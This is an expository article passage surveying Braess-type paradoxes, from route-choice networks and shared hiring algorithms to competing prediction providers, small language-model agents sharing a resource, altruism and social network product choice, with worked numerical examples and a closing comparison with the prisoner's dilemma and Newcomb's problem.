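Acemoglu and colleagues found exactly which networks exclude the informational paradox when all drivers share one origin and one destination. The network must consist of one or more stretches in a row, and within each stretch every route must have at least one road that no other route uses. The example doesn't meet this condition because the route over A and C shares A with one route and C with another, so it has no road of its own. The example would meet it without the direct road, because it would then be two stretches with two parallel roads each.

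In a network that passes the test, drivers who switch to a newly discovered route always reduce traffic along the whole of some route they already know, and they can go back to it. The newcomers in the example reduced traffic only on road B. They still needed C for the second half of the trip and had just filled it up, so the old route over B and C now takes 2¾ too.

If only one group lacks information and it learns about all the roads at once, a weaker condition rules out the paradox: the network only has to be series-parallel. Acemoglu and colleagues think few real networks meet the stricter condition, and conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. As with Braess's original paradox, this does not establish how often it happens.

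### Steering drivers with signals

If drivers can know too much, a navigation service might do better by choosing what to tell them. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* tested this in a 2025 simulation of the textbook version of Braess's network with the free link. Its 100 to 900 drivers were Q-learners, simple programs that estimate how good each route is, usually pick the one they rate best, and occasionally try another.

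Before each trip, the service shows each driver a signal, say a colour. The colours have no fixed meaning, but each driver keeps separate estimates for each one. The service knows these estimates, so it can show a driver a colour under which he currently prefers one of the old routes, or one under which the next trip will lower his opinion of the shortcut.

The researchers ran each setting 40 times for 10,000 rounds. Without signals, the drivers did somewhat better than the equilibrium time of 2 units but never reached the optimum of 1.5. With 3 well-chosen signals, they did about as well as without any, though they settled sooner. With 93, they came very close to the optimum. Signals chosen at random gave the worst results, and with 3 random signals the drivers ended up at the equilibrium.

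This works only because the drivers learn imperfectly. In a very large crowd of fully rational drivers, recommendations cannot change the equilibrium. The signals contain no information about the roads, and the service works by making drivers underrate the shortcut. The researchers themselves use the word "tricking" and warn that a service could use the same method for purposes other than shorter trips. The service would also have to know what every driver believes, which no real service does.

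### One hiring algorithm for every firm

Like drivers, employers hiring from the same pool do better when they spread out. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a more accurate hiring algorithm can lower the quality of the people hired, which they call a type of Braess's paradox.

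In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an outside vendor's ranking. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, and one is outstanding. Hiring her is worth 100 to a firm, and hiring either of the others is worth next to nothing. For the mistakes, take one of the models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let each such error make a ranking 3 times less likely if it comes from a recruiter, and 3.5 times less likely if it comes from the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the outstanding candidate first 69 percent of the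 time and the algorithm does so 73 percent of the time. Each firm can expect the following:

| Own method | Other firm's method | Own expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 47.5 |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 49.9 |
| Recruiter | Algorithm | 45.9 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 47.0 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does. Both firms adopt it, and both get 47.0 instead of 47.5.

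The outstanding candidate goes unhired in 5 percent of cases when both firms use recruiters and in 6 percent when both use the algorithm. The firm that hires first passes over her in 31 percent of cases with a recruiter and 27 percent with the algorithm. But when both firms use the algorithm, the second firm uses the same ranking, and it misses her in 22 percent of the cases where the first firm did. When the firms use separate recruiters, the second recruiter judges the candidates afresh and misses her in only 16 percent of such cases.

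Only algorithms slightly better than the recruiters cause harm, just as only a mediocre pump hurt the neighbours in the well example. The recruiters' accuracy here is 3. If the algorithm's accuracy is below about 3.25, a firm would rather keep its recruiter when the other firm has the algorithm. If it is above about 3.87, both firms gain.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a harmful range exists whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, as does a three-candidate model in which evaluators see each candidate's true quality plus random error of a common kind.

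In other models, sharing a ranking does not leave firms worse off. With 15 candidates and a certain type of error in the rankings, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by getting an equally accurate one of its own. In another standard model, each place on the list is filled by a random draw from the remaining candidates, weighted by quality. A firm choosing after its rival then does equally well, on average, with the second name on a shared list or the best remaining name on a separate one.

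The losses that Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are small. In a case with three firms and four candidates, each firm's payoff drops from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case the total falls by about 4 percent. They left open how large the losses could get. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since shown, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that the price of anarchy in this kind of hiring is at most 2 for any number of firms, algorithms and recruiters.

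Their proof compares the equilibrium with the best pattern of choices. In equilibrium, firms that chose earlier have already hired some of the people a firm would hire in the best pattern. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium already contains that half. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and the firms' results would add up to at least that much if each firm, on its own, switched to the advice it uses in the best pattern. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so together the firms must already be getting at least that much.

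The argument that limits the harm in Braess's paradox also applies here, so a new algorithm can cut the total quality of hires by at most half. This limit holds only if no candidate is worse than an empty post and every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without the condition on advice, there is no limit.

Congestion adds to the problem when firms choose at the same time, because a shared ranking leads them all to pursue the same candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) assumes that firms share an algorithm and examines how they should use it. Total welfare can be far higher if firms account for how the others will use the ranking than if they simply follow it.

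Raghavan has also become less worried about monoculture in general. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common complaint that it shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They accept that several different algorithms together hold more information than one of them used everywhere. A shared algorithm also tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates and learns little about the rest. But a vendor could combine the different algorithms into one, and the firms would then do at least as well as before, though Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is practical.

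### Competing providers that become too similar

In the hiring model, the firms' decisions are alike because they buy from the same vendor. Competing companies can also become alike without sharing a vendor, and better technology can make this more likely. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models several providers of predictions, such as music or search services, that each want as many users as possible. Each user goes to a provider that predicts correctly for them, choosing at random if several do.

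Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 60 percent of users and "no" for the rest, and providers cannot tell the users apart. A single provider would say "yes" to everybody and be wrong 40 percent of the time. With three providers, two say "yes" and split 60 percent of the market, and the third says "no" and gets 40 percent. This is an equilibrium, because the provider saying "no" would get only a third of the market if it switched to "yes". Every user finds a provider that is right for them, so the error rate is zero.

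Then all three providers get better data, which splits the users into two groups of equal size. In the first group, 60 percent need "no" and 40 percent need "yes". In the second, 80 percent need "yes" and 20 percent need "no". A single provider would now be wrong only 30 percent of the time. In the first group, competition still produces both answers. But in the second, a provider that said "no" would win only 20 percent of the users, less than the third it gets if all three say "yes". So all three say "yes", and one in five users in that group can't get the right answer from any provider. Across both groups, the error rate rises from 0 to 10 percent.

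With two possible answers and *m* equally popular providers, a provider will offer the less common answer only if more than 1/*m* of the users in a group need it. If better data pushes the share below that level, providers stop offering the answer and the users who needed it lose. The providers as a whole neither gain nor lose, because their market shares add up to one. With more providers, this loss to users is smaller and doesn't occur until the data are better. It can't occur with two equally popular providers, because no more than half of the users ever need the less common answer, so neither provider offers it.

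Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated providers that classified images using features from five older neural networks of increasing quality. Better features always lowered the error of a provider on its own, but sometimes raised users' error when providers competed.

The model assumes that users can find the provider that is right for them. That is plausible for music, where people know what they like when they hear it, but much less plausible for medical advice. If people cannot tell which answer is correct, having many providers that disagree is of little use to them.

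### AI agents that share a limited resource

In the future, devices may compete directly for things like charging slots or radio bandwidth, with software deciding when to try. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven AI agents choose in each round whether to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them. Each agent ran a small language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, on a list of how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds. The software used the model's prediction to calculate how likely the next round was to stay within capacity. The agent then tended to follow this forecast or do the opposite, depending on a number Johnson calls its disposition.

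Johnson varied four features:

- whether the agents ran different language models or identical ones
- whether their dispositions changed with experience
- whether they formed groups with agents of similar disposition
- how scarce the resource was

Combinations of the first three gave five levels of sophistication. At the simplest level, each agent flipped a coin, weighted so that on average as many agents turned up as the resource could serve. At the highest level, the agents ran different models, learned, and formed groups. The measure of failure was overload, the share of rounds in which more agents tried to use the resource than it could serve.

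The effect reverses when capacity is about half the number of agents. Below that point, the coin-flippers overload the resource least, and above about 0.6 the two most sophisticated levels hardly overload it at all. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, while seven coin-flippers would do so in about 26 percent. Johnson found the same turning point with 11 and 15 agents.

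Agents with identical models that learn did worst under scarcity, because all seven can end up moving together. When groups form, the agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, so at most a few move together. With room for two agents, forming groups cut overload by about 12 percentage points. With plenty of room, it made overload slightly more common.

Overload is a poor measure of how well the agents do. An agent scores a point for using the resource when there is room or for holding back when there isn't, and loses a point otherwise. If there is room for only one of the seven agents, the group scores −5 in total when exactly one uses the resource and +3 when two do. The agents as a group can therefore score more when the resource fails. The harm falls on those who depend on the resource, such as the patients in Johnson's example of hospital monitors that share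 a wireless channel.

The measure also ignores idle capacity. In the population that formed groups, three or four agents turned up on average even when there was room for more. That alone would make overload common with room for one or two and rare with room for six, which may explain much of the change near one half. The coin-flippers also have an advantage that has little to do with their simplicity, because their designer set the coin's odds to match the capacity, which the other agents never learn.

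Johnson's language models are tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and they didn't change during the experiment. He argues that small devices without a reliable internet connection will run models of this size. He also cites tests by Mori and colleagues, who put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game and found that the larger models did worse. Newer models have since replaced all three. The agents could only use the resource or hold back, and they formed groups because an added rule required it. Johnson leaves open whether they would do so without the rule.

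## What the cases share and how the literature classifies them

One short formula explains most of the losses among drivers, commuters, foragers and competing firms. It is easiest to derive when the players are identical, each chooses how much of something to do (drive, produce, search for food), and their conditions improve only slightly.

### A formula for small improvements

In equilibrium, each player already does the amount that suits him best. Doing slightly more or less makes almost no difference to him, just as the ground is nearly level at the top of a hill. When a small improvement leads everyone to adjust, a player's own adjustment therefore hardly affects his payoff, and only two effects remain:

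change in payoff = direct effect + externality × change in the others' activity

The externality here is the change in a player's payoff when each of the others increases their activity by one unit. It is negative if their activity harms him. The direct effect of an improvement is never negative, so a player loses only if the others' response harms him more than the improvement helps him.

In equilibrium, the net reward for doing a little more is zero. The others respond because the improvement changes this reward. Suppose the improvement raises it by *i*, and it shrinks by *k* for each unit by which everybody's activity rises. Activity then rises by *i*/*k*, which brings the reward back to zero. The equilibrium is stable if *k* is positive, because each person would then want to cut back if everyone accidentally did slightly too much.

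In the example of the road beside a railway, widening the road makes driving 7.5 minutes faster than the train at the old level of traffic, so *i* is 7.5. Each extra driver adds 0.055 minutes to the drive. If the train always takes 45 minutes, *k* is 0.055 and about 136 more people drive. If each person who leaves the train also makes the train trip 0.03 minutes longer, the advantage of driving shrinks by only 0.025 minutes per extra driver, and 300 more people drive. They add 16.5 minutes to the drive, more than the 7.5 minutes the wider road saved, so everyone's trip takes longer than before.

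For a payoff *u*(*x*, *y*, *θ*), where *x* is a player's own activity, *y* that of each other player and *θ* the quality of the conditions, the formula is

d*u*/d*θ* = *u*₃ + *u*₂ · *u*₁₃ / (−*u*₁₁ − *u*₁₂)

The subscripts mark rates of change. For example, *u*₂ is the rate at which the payoff changes with *y*, and *u*₁₃ is the rate at which the reward for raising one's own activity changes with *θ*. For *n* firms whose unit costs fall slightly, the direct effect is *q*, each firm's output, and the strategic effect is −*q*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1 − *E*). They sum to *q*(2 − *E*)/(*n* + 1 − *E*), whose sign gives Seade's condition again. With four firms and *E* = 3, each firm loses one and a half times as much from the others' extra output as it saves directly.

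### Two ways to lose

In a stable equilibrium, an improvement can hurt everyone in two ways. It can encourage an activity that harms others, or it can discourage an activity that helps them.

Braess's drivers crowd onto the narrow roads, commuters drive instead of taking the train, managers forward jobs to each other's computers, and firms with lower costs oversupply the market. All of them do more of something that harms the others in their group. The two hiring firms also fit this pattern, since a firm that adopts the vendor's algorithm lowers its rival's expected payoff.

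Foragers lose because abundant food discourages searching, and scroungers depend on the food that searchers find. In that game, each animal's average payoff is *γ*, the measure of abundance, plus *p*, the probability that an animal searches. With three animals, a finder's share of 0.2 and *γ* = 0.5, a small increase in *γ* lowers *p* by about 1.67 times as much, so each animal eats less on average. Well-paid workers who reduce their effort, and farmers who stop pooling their harvests after a forecast, similarly withdraw something useful.

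The most dangerous improvements change incentives a great deal but help little directly. In Braess's network with six cars, taking a minute off the new road doesn't directly help a driver on an old route, and the change in traffic makes his trip 9/13 of a minute longer. A driver on the shortcut saves the full minute but loses 22/13 minutes to the change in traffic, so his trip also gets 9/13 of a minute longer. The barely useful pump and the algorithm only slightly better than a recruiter fit this description too. But an improvement that raises payoffs without changing anyone's incentives cannot hurt anybody. If a government gave each of the four firms a fixed sum and no new firm entered, output would stay the same and every firm would be better off.

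The size of *k* also matters. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, who described the firm that lost when its home market improved, called actions strategic substitutes if each player wants to do less when the others do more, and strategic complements if each wants to do more. Substitutes make *k* larger, which dampens everyone's response, while complements make it smaller, so the players' responses reinforce each other and a moderate harm to others can grow into a large loss for all.

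### Larger changes, jumps and players who move in turn

For large improvements and unequal players, the loss is limited for a different reason. In the new equilibrium, a player does at least as well as he would by returning to his old choice, and the improvement itself has not made that choice worse. His loss is therefore at most the harm that the others' new choices would have done to him under the old conditions. In Braess's network, the others' switch raises the time on an old route from 83 minutes to 92, and every driver loses exactly nine minutes. At the well, a neighbour who kept drawing sparingly without a pump would have lost 2 when the other switched, but he loses only 1 because he can use a pump too.

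The formula for small changes fails when the equilibrium jumps. In the game with two foraging animals, for example, a tiny increase in food can make both stop searching at once. The formula also assumes that players take each other's choices as given. In the bid prepared by two colleagues, the first worked because the second would copy him. The raise hurt her by changing how she would respond to his choice, which the formula leaves out. The formula does not apply to springs or power grids, which have no payoffs, or to the simulated ants, which follow a habit instead of choosing the best path.

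An improvement leaves nobody worse off if doing more helps the other players, the players' actions are complements, and the improvement rewards doing more. Nobody then wants to do less than at the old equilibrium, and anyone who does more gives the others a reason to do more too, so activity can only go up. At the new equilibrium, each player benefits from others doing at least as much as before and could still have kept his old level of activity, so he is no worse off. This holds for improvements of any size and for players who differ.

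Winter's theorem is consistent with this, even though his two-worker teams are vulnerable precisely when their tasks are complementary. The two colleagues meet all three conditions, and a raise increases their effort if both choose at the same time. The raise backfires only when one acts after watching the other.

### When altruism makes a group worse off

A group may suffer these losses even if its members care about each other. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, studied groups in which everyone gives the same weight *r* to the others' payoffs. He found that the effect of raising *r* on members' material payoffs depends on whether the equilibrium is stable.

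This follows from the formula. Altruism changes nobody's material payoff when choices are held fixed, so its direct effect is zero. Its effect on incentives equals the externality, because an altruist does less of what harms others and more of what helps them. When people start to care slightly about each other, the change in payoff is therefore the externality squared, divided by *k*. Since a square is never negative, a little altruism never lowers payoffs if *k* is positive and never raises them if *k* is negative.

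Travel times on Braess's roads rise with traffic, so the equilibrium is stable and altruism helps. If each driver counts a minute of delay to others as 0.2 minutes of his own, only about one of the six cars takes the shortcut, and the average trip falls from 92 minutes to about 86. If the weight is 0.48, nobody takes it and every trip takes 83 minutes. Drivers who count others' delays in full behave as if they paid the toll that restores the optimum.

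Milchtaich also describes a public good that becomes more productive as people contribute more. Suppose each person in a large group has one unit of money, and an average contribution of *y* produces a good worth 1.5*y* + *y*² to everybody. Each person gives weight *r* to what his contribution adds to the good and 1 − *r* to his own payoff. With *r* = ¼, one equilibrium has an average contribution of 0.75 and leaves each person 0.94 better off than if nobody contributed. With *r* = ⅓, the corresponding equilibrium has an average contribution of 0.25 and a gain of only 0.19.

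But these equilibria are tipping points, where *k* is negative. If the average rises slightly above the equilibrium, everyone wants to give the whole unit, and if it falls slightly below, nobody wants to give anything. Suppose a group is at 0.75 when its members become more altruistic. This lowers the tipping point to well below 0.75, so contributions rise to the full unit and each person gains 1.5.

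Some of the harmful cases are harder to dismiss. In a variant of rock–paper–scissors, Milchtaich found that the only equilibrium pays each of two selfish players 0.069 on average. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.4, the average falls to 0.038. His definition of stability depends on whether players who moved one after another to a nearby strategy would lose on average, and by that definition the equilibrium is neither stable nor definitely unstable. He also showed that altruism can make everyone worse off at equilibria that are stable in another common sense, where a population returns to them as better-paid strategies spread.

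### People who copy their neighbours

Individual improvements can leave the group worse off even in games where people gain by choosing what their friends choose, because joining one group can mean leaving another. *Paradoxes in Social Networks with Multiple Products*, by Krzysztof Apt, Evangelos Markakis and Sunil Simon, describes people who each choose a product or go without. A person gains more from a product when more of the friends who influence them use it, and every product has a fixed cost. The paper sorts the networks where paradoxes occur into four types, according to what happens when the range of products available to one person changes.

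| Type of network | Change to one person's options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | One more product | An equilibrium that is worse for the group |
| Fragile | One more product | People keep switching forever |
| Inefficient | One product fewer | An equilibrium that is better for the group |
| Unsafe | One product fewer | People keep switching forever |

A network is "inefficient" here only if the group gains from losing an option, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Vulnerable networks correspond to Braess's paradox, and inefficient ones to the reverse case, in which closing a road shortens trips. In fragile and unsafe networks, the group never reaches a new equilibrium to compare with the old one.

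Apt, Markakis and Simon give an example with six people, which works with slightly simpler numbers too. The products are three messaging apps, Red, Blue and Green. Using any app costs 1, and using none pays 0. One person always uses Blue and another always uses Green. The other four have these options:

- Gina can use Blue or Green. The loyal Blue user is worth 2 to her and Hugo is worth 4, if they use the same app as she does.
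- Hugo can use only Green. The loyal Green user is worth 2 to him, and Jan would be worth 4.
- Ines can use Red or Blue. Jan is worth 4 to her and Gina is worth 6.
- Jan can use only Red. Ines is worth 4 to him.

At first Gina and Hugo use Green while Ines and Jan use Red, and nobody wants to change. Then Hugo gets access to Red.

| Step | Who switches | From | To | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
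| 1 | Hugo | Green | Red | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Gina | Green | Blue | −1 to 1 |
| 3 | Ines | Red | Blue | 3 to 5 |
| 4 | Jan | Red | None | −1 to 0 |
| 5 | Hugo | Red | Green | −1 to 1 |
| 6 | Gina | Blue | Green | 1 to 3 |
| 7 | Ines | Blue | None | −1 to 0 |

Every step raises the payoff of the person who takes it. At the end, Hugo and Gina are back where they started, while Ines and Jan have each lost 3 and no longer use an app.

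Braess's network is similar up to a point, but its drivers still use the new road in the end, and closing it restores the old travel times. Here nobody ends up using the new option, and taking Red away from Hugo would not help, because the final pattern was already an equilibrium before he got it. His brief use of Red moved everyone from a good equilibrium to a bad one, and only a joint decision by Ines and Jan could bring the group back.

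Apt, Markakis and Simon also distinguish between losses that some sequence of profitable moves leads to and losses that every such sequence leads to. They separately distinguish between cases where everyone loses and cases where some lose and nobody gains. The loss in the example is inevitable but doesn't affect everyone. No loss can affect everyone in a network that includes a person whom nobody influences, like the two loyal users, because that person's payoff never changes.

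Their theorem for two products rules out inevitable losses of either kind. Suppose one person gets a second product and switches to it. Everyone who then prefers that product adopts it, everyone who would rather use nothing stops, and the process repeats. Each adoption makes the new product more attractive to its users, so none of them wants to leave it. The process ends in an equilibrium where the person who switched first is better off than at the start, so at least one sequence of moves avoids the loss. In the example with three apps, Hugo's switch left him worse off because Gina could move on to Blue.

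This left open whether a new product can make it inevitable that everyone ends up worse off when there are three or more products. Apt and Simon (2013), in *Social Network Games with Obligatory Product Selection*, had found networks where this happens, but only when everyone must use some product. Raskin and Nikitenkov settled the question in 2016, in *Paradoxical examples of social networks games with product choice*, with a network they call a cascade. It needs three products and at least 30 people, and adding two more people makes it vulnerable in the strongest sense.

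Most people in a cascade can use only two of the three products. Each follows one strong influence if he can and a weaker, fixed preference if he can't, so one person's switch passes down the whole chain. Most of each person's payoff comes from many faint influences, but these are always split almost evenly between the products he can use, so they never affect his choice. They reward products he can use in one state of the cascade and a product he can't use in the other. Giving one person a new option can flip the cascade from the first state to the second, and a large enough cascade can make everyone's loss arbitrarily large.

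Raskin and Nikitenkov then used cascades to build a single network that is vulnerable, fragile, inefficient and unsafe. They also showed that strengthening one person's influence on another can lower everyone's payoff, so the loss can occur even when no option is added. Their networks prove that such losses are possible, but they are so carefully constructed that they don't indicate how often a real group of friends would suffer one.

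### Sorting the cases by who loses

Other classifications are looser. In 1988 Joel Cohen, who later worked on queues with Frank Kelly, wrote of "structural surprises", a label that fits any case in which the structure of a situation, rather than a mistake, produces the unexpected result. The strong and weak forms of Braess's paradox separate harm to users from harm to resources. Cases can also be classified by what improves, who loses and whether independent players can avoid the loss. In the table, "inevitable" means that players who each follow their own interest always end up with the loss.

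| Case | What improves | What people then do | Who loses | Is the loss inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braess's network with six cars | A new road | Crowd the narrow roads | Every driver | Yes |
| Road beside a railway that cuts its service | Road capacity | Drive more | Every traveller | Yes, unless the city pays to keep the old timetable |
| Open fishery with a depleted stock | Fishing gear | Fish harder | People who eat fish, but not the fishers in the long run | Yes |
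| Four firms with inelastic demand | Production costs | Produce more | Every firm, while buyers gain more | Yes |
| Two foraging animals | Food supply | Stop searching | Both animals | Yes |
| Two colleagues and a bid | Bonus | The first stops working | The second colleague and the employer | No, if she would refuse to work alone |
| Two farmers | Weather forecast | Stop pooling harvests | Both, judged before the forecast | No, if they sign before the forecast |
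| Two hiring firms | Access to an accurate algorithm | Use the same ranking | Both firms | Yes |
| Three providers of predictions | Data | Give the same answer | Users, but not the providers | Yes |
| Six friends and three apps | One person's options | Switch in a chain | Two of the six | Yes |

Many of these answers would change if the examples used different numbers. Larger groups of foragers or workers may have several equilibria, and some members may gain. The column on who loses also shows how loosely people use the word "paradox". They apply it both to Braess's network, where every member of the group loses, and to the four firms, which lose less than their customers gain.

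### Is Braess's paradox a prisoner's dilemma?

Many accounts explain Braess's paradox as a prisoner's dilemma with more players. In a prisoner's dilemma, one action is best for each player whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if nobody took it. Third Bit's *Braess's Paradox* (2026), a blog post, calls the paradox the same logic on a larger scale. *Does Braess's paradox show up in markets*, a forum post, suggests that the comparison holds only for some numbers.

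In Braess's own network, the new road does harm when demand *d* is between 2.58 and 8.89, but drivers face a prisoner's dilemma only when *d* is between 2.58 and about 3.64. A prisoner's dilemma requires the shortcut to be each driver's best choice whatever the others do, so it must beat an old route even when all *d* cars take it. The new road and the second narrow road together then take 10 + 11*d* minutes, against 50 for the empty wide road they replace, so the shortcut is always the best choice only if *d* is below about 3.64.

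With six cars, the shortcut is not always a driver's best choice. If all six took it, each trip would last 136 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need only 111. Each driver wants to avoid the choice that too many others have made, so the situation is closer to the game of chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. The simple 18-player network from the route-choice experiments is a real prisoner's dilemma, because the shortcut is always the best choice there.

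The comparison matters in philosophy because of Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a larger sum in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds the small sum, but people who take only the closed box usually leave richer. Andrew Irvine argued in 1993 that this problem has the same structure as Braess's paradox. As Vishal Johnson (2025) outlines it in *Newcomb's Paradox*, the argument links Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma, the dilemma to free riding in larger groups, and free riding to Cohen and Kelly's queues. Irvine regarded them all as cases where independent choices lead to an inefficient equilibrium, and concluded that Newcomb's problem is no harder than the others. He solved it by giving up the assumption that the predictor's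 past success guarantees that its next guess will be right.

Louis Marinoff replied in 1996 that the problems in this chain are similar but not identical. He argued that the queues differ in structure from both Braess's network and the prisoner's dilemma, and that the dilemma is not a Newcomb problem either. The earlier example with three jobs per unit of time supports him on the queues. If nine tenths of the jobs took the shortcut and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the shortcut would take 14⅓ units of time and an old route only 8⅔. A job would then do much better by skipping the shortcut, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma defecting is always better for the individual.

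Inefficiency is also too broad to be what these cases share. Pigou's two roads have an inefficient equilibrium too, but improving them never causes a reversal. Irvine treated Newcomb's problem as the limiting case with a single player, but an improvement cannot make a lone player worse off, because no one else responds and only the direct effect remains in the formula.
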